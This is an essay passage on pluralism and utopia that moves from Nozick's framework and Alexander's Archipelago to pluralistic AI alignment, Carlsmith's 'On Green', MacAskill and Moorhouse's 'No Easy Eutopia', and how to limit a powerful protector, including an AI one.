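The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and live in it, but everybody you create can do the same. If Anna creates a world where she is queen and takes everything her subjects make, they will create an identical world without her and move there. She can keep them only by giving them at least as much as she takes. The worlds that last are those whose members can't think of a better one that would also last, and different people will settle in different worlds.

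Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposed the nearest equivalent, a large number of communities that people may found, join if the members will have them, and leave. He asked whether one kind of life could be best for everyone on a list that included Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Allen Ginsberg and the Buddha. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes a passage in which he calls it "enormously unlikely" that anybody could design a single ideal pattern, even if one existed. People would find good communities by trying them and abandoning the bad ones. This argument against an engineered utopia is better than Sirius's because it works even if the engineers have broad tastes.

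A minimal state would protect people from violence, theft and fraud, enforce contracts, and guarantee the right to leave. Nozick later wrote that a society may force people only to respect each other's negative rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. Communities could otherwise make their own rules, so a village could ban dancing if it let residents leave. *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that some communities would be highly illiberal.

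### Alexander's islands

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) presents a similar idea as a story. A wizard discovers empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony writes a charter and admits people who agree with it.

Alexander starts from a weakness in Mill's rule. When he was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would take one. Nobody forced or robbed him, but being free to refuse didn't help much. If the law counts such indirect harms, every faction can demand a ban on whatever it thinks corrupts society. On the islands, dieters could found a colony without doughnuts and leave everyone else alone.

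The wizard also sets up a central government called UniGov, which has these jobs:

- It keeps an army to stop any community from invading another.
- It stops communities from harming each other at a distance, for example through carbon emissions.
- It prevents anyone from broadcasting media into a community that doesn't want them.
- It gives a free ticket to anybody who wants to leave, and destroys any city that tries to stop them.
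- It sets strict rules on raising children and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands.
- It may tax people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

Alexander says UniGov does "very very little", but it has the only army, checks how every family treats its children and polices what crosses each border. The ban on unwanted media would also harm the arts. People on an island that had opted out of outside music would never hear James Brown, and musicians there would have nothing new to borrow from.

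### Children and the cost of leaving

None of these arrangements deals satisfactorily with children, who live under rules they never accepted. Mill wanted education to be compulsory but would have let parents choose the school, because he feared state schools would make everybody alike. The state would test children only on facts and on what other people believe. Nozick thought children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, although their parents might not want them to know that there is a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

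UniGov's teacher is the most practical of these ideas, but it means that every child on a thousand islands takes the same class. Alexander wants the class to give a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and islanders would disagree about what that is. Knowing about the ticket also doesn't make a nine-year-old free to use it. And if parents could redesign their children's minds, a community might make its children never want to leave, and the free ticket would go unused.

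Adults rarely leave either. Alexander admits that very few Americans move to Canada over politics, even though many prefer its policies, and that few move between states for that reason. UniGov pays the fare, but it doesn't replace the home, job or family a person leaves behind. Ben and nine friends might each be willing to go if the others came too, but all stay because nobody wants to go first.

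The right to leave can help even people who never use it. Alexander argues that a factory owner will treat workers better if they can easily go elsewhere. The owner has this incentive only while he needs workers, so the protection would weaken if machines did the work. A community could also ask people to sign the right away. Mill thought nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, whereas Nozick thought a free system would allow it. Sirius's picture depends on Mill's rule, since people who have signed themselves over to one community can't dip into another.

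### Communities that grow and misfits who stay

One community can displace another without using force. Nozick distinguished utopians who would force everyone into their pattern from those who hope to persuade everyone and those who only want their pattern to exist somewhere. His state restrains those who use force. A persuasive community could still win over everyone else, and a rich one could buy their land, since the competitive pressure that threatens party-goers would also operate between islands. Nozick would not object if everyone freely moved to the same place, although Sirius would have lost.

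Leaving also does little to preserve deviance, because whether someone is deviant depends on the people nearby. Suppose ten villages each have 100 people, ten of whom are misfits. UniGov gives all 100 misfits a ticket, and they found an eleventh village. There are now more kinds of village and the misfits may be much happier, but the original ten villages have no misfits left, and everybody in the eleventh fits in. The number of misfits has fallen from 100 to zero, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

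Pranks need people with different ways of living to mix, for a similar reason. Joaquin Phoenix could baffle Sean Combs because Combs was running an ordinary music business and had no reason to expect a hoax. At a permanent Burning Man, Combs would have guessed at once. Mill's arrangement is better for pranks because his eccentrics stay among neighbours who disapprove of them but have to leave them alone.

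Alexander's more modest suggestion combines some of the advantages of both. Since no empty islands are available, he recommends letting society split into subcultures. He could spend nearly all his time with other rationalists if he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and even without moving he was closer to Finns and Australians online than to his next-door neighbours. Someone can leave a subculture in an evening without moving house, but members can still annoy the people who live near them. This arrangement is the closest to Sirius's picture, though online subcultures depend on whoever runs the websites.

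### Pluralism inside AI systems

If most people rely on a few AI systems, those systems may affect how varied people's lives are as much as any island's laws do. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect people's different values.

For example, suppose Anna is listening to a good band at one in the morning on a Tuesday and asks a model whether to stay. Of every 100 people in her city, 70 would tell her to go home, 25 to stay, and 5 to climb onto the stage.

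| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What Anna gets | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton (after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinions) | Gives the range of reasonable answers in one reply | Reasons for going home and reasons for staying | The stage, if developers consider it unreasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that somebody chooses | Advice to stay, if she asks for a festival-goer's view | Any perspective she doesn't think of |
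| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | "Go home" 70% of the time, "stay" 25%, the stage 5% | Anything that nobody in the population suggests yet |

If a million people asked a distributional model, about 50,000 would get the suggestion about the stage, while a model that always gave the most popular answer would never make it. This kind of pluralism suits parties and jokes better than medicine, where people don't want a model to recommend a drug dose in proportion to its popularity. Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that standard tuning may make models match human populations less well, which is consistent with the loss of variety that other researchers found in models' writing.

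Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide which goals an AI system pursues. Under their proposal, Anna could pick a model that does whatever she asks or one that holds her to her long-term goals and sends her home. Her choice would protect her dancing if she values it enough to say so. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many separate bodies to oversee AI instead of one company or government.

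Many practices don't come with a stated value. Laukkonen and colleagues describe research that measures flourishing by health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They favour a broad definition, and dancing could count under several of these headings, but the spoons that vanished from Anna's office are hard to place, as are the old men Sirius saw talking on a corner in Chinatown. If a planner asked the men what they valued, they might say company and fresh air. A system that represented those values perfectly could still replace their corner with a pleasant community garden.

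Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that asking people may not be enough, because they differ in what they notice before they disagree about values, and much of what they observe remains unspoken, bodily or socially suppressed. He thinks these differences are useful because each person can detect errors that others miss. So he wants AI to aim for "processability, not agreement", by which he means helping people with different outlooks make sense of each other without having to agree.

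This proposal is theoretical, but if it worked it would improve on a list of values, because the men on the corner could object to the garden without first having to explain in general terms why corners matter. It would also spoil some pranks, such as the Combs scene, which Sirius enjoyed because there was nothing for Combs to decode. An assistant that explained Phoenix to Combs as they talked would have helped the two men understand each other, but it would also have ended the joke.

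The simplest way to protect unstated practices is to leave them alone. That requires the people or machines in charge to put some value on things they don't understand.

### On Green

Carlsmith (2024) defends something like this attitude in *On Green*. He knows the rationalist world well and shares many of its views. He borrows the colours of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which blue stands roughly for knowledge, black for power, white for morality and red for passion. Green stands for nature, tradition and a willingness to let things be. His model of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once calmed a mountain to prevent an earthquake but lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

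Carlsmith thinks rationalists and effective altruists tend towards "green-blindness", meaning they either miss what green has to offer or treat it as a simple error. They can easily translate green into terms they accept, such as a warning that we don't know enough to interfere, that interfering would violate somebody's rights, or that we are too weak to succeed. The warnings about ignorance and weakness would lose much of their force once a superintelligence had enough knowledge and power, but Carlsmith believes something of green would remain.

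His example is a giant, ancient redwood that somebody casually cuts down for lumber. He feels this is wrong and thinks the tree deserves a kind of respect that he can't fully define. The usual reasons, such as future medicines, other people's enjoyment or the animals that live there, don't explain his feeling, and he doesn't claim that the tree is conscious. He also thinks people can take joy in meeting something they haven't mastered, and he retells the story of a God who could have controlled everything but chose to create beings who might turn away from him.

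A superintelligence with this attitude would be a good neighbour to the men on the corner without needing to know what the corner was for. Some AI safety research has partly the same aim, such as work on systems that optimise less hard or avoid large side effects, though Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky has largely given up on that line of work.

Carlsmith admits that green can be passive and can make people accept bad things because they are old or natural. He also says it doesn't easily explain why people should cure cancer but not death. He suspects that he respects the redwood partly because it is big, and he accepts that this kind of respect may be confused. He also thinks Le Guin's utopia, a stable society with a modest standard of living, is not ambitious enough.

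Sirius's examples expose another weakness in green, which gives more authority to whatever has lasted a long time and so would favour a village dance over a fake rap career. Pranks and ecstatic dancing seem closer to red than to green. Carlsmith's joy in what he hasn't mastered covers them better than his respect for the ancient does, since nobody had mastered Phoenix.

### Variety is not enough

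The philosopher William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) raises a different challenge to pluralism. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Fin Moorhouse describe a future that most people would find wonderful, where everybody is happy and free, people can choose among many cultures, and war has ended. They argue that even this future could lose most of the value it might have had, because a single moral mistake could outweigh everything that went right.

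For example, every community in an archipelago might use conscious software as unpaid servants. The islands could differ widely in their dances and marriages and still all commit the same wrong. Nobody would notice it by comparing islands, and the software couldn't ask UniGov for passage to another one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors. If a future scores 100% on four factors and 10% on a fifth, multiplying the scores gives 10% of the best possible value, while averaging them gives 82%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends a lot on multiplying rather than averaging. Someone could also reasonably consider billions of happy, varied lives a success even if something far better was possible.

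But the argument does show that more variety doesn't always make a future better, since an island that mistreats children adds variety too. Pluralists can reply, with Mill, that variety helps people discover their mistakes. This reply is plausible when victims can speak and outsiders can hear them, but weaker when each island decides what news to let in. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether groups with different ideals could bargain. People who want dance halls on Earth and people who want to fill distant galaxies with something worthwhile have little reason to fight, provided neither side can gain by making threats.

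### The problem of the protector

Each of these arrangements needs somebody to protect it, but a protector strong enough to keep the engineers out of Burning Man could also run it. This is a problem for Sirius, who wanted spaces outside any "totalizing grasp".

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks Nozick's framework fails for a related reason. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he objects that even a minimal state has to collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus. A permanent festival where people give things away could easily be one such community. A state that guarantees the right to leave also has to decide what that right involves, which draws it into communities' affairs. Kukathas would prefer anarchy, but without a protector, a small community would depend on the goodwill of larger ones.

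More advanced technology wouldn't remove the problem. Desmond argues that even if machines did all the drudgery and everyone had a good house, one thing would remain scarce, namely "who gets to decide". People would still want different things, and some decisions would still bind everyone.

Burning Man itself has tried operating with little protection. In *Greetings from Burning Man!*, Sterling (1996) describes taking his children to what *Wired* called "the Temporary Autonomous Zone, where survival is a personal choice". The anarchist writer Hakim Bey had used the term for free spaces that dissolve before the state can crush them. In 1996, a motorcyclist died in a collision with a van. Artforum reports that officials then paid closer attention, and that the organisers banned guns and drew up a city plan. The festival survived and grew, but it takes place on federal land and needs a government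 permit.

Bey's method can still work for a warehouse party, because the police are busy and the party ends by morning. It would fail against a superintelligence that could watch every warehouse at once, unless something limited what it saw or did.

People could limit a protector by dividing its powers among bodies that check each other, as Laukkonen and colleagues suggest for AI, although those bodies might come to agree. They could also keep the right to replace it, but that right would be hard to enforce if the protector controlled the only army. Or they could forbid it to look inside communities. That would give Sirius most of what he wanted, because the protector couldn't manage what it couldn't see.

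However, a protector that never looks inside can't find a child whose parents are hurting her, or conscious software kept in a cellar. If it looks everywhere, no space is beyond its reach. One compromise is to let it enter only when somebody inside asks for help. This would protect most adults, but not a child who has never learned that she can ask.
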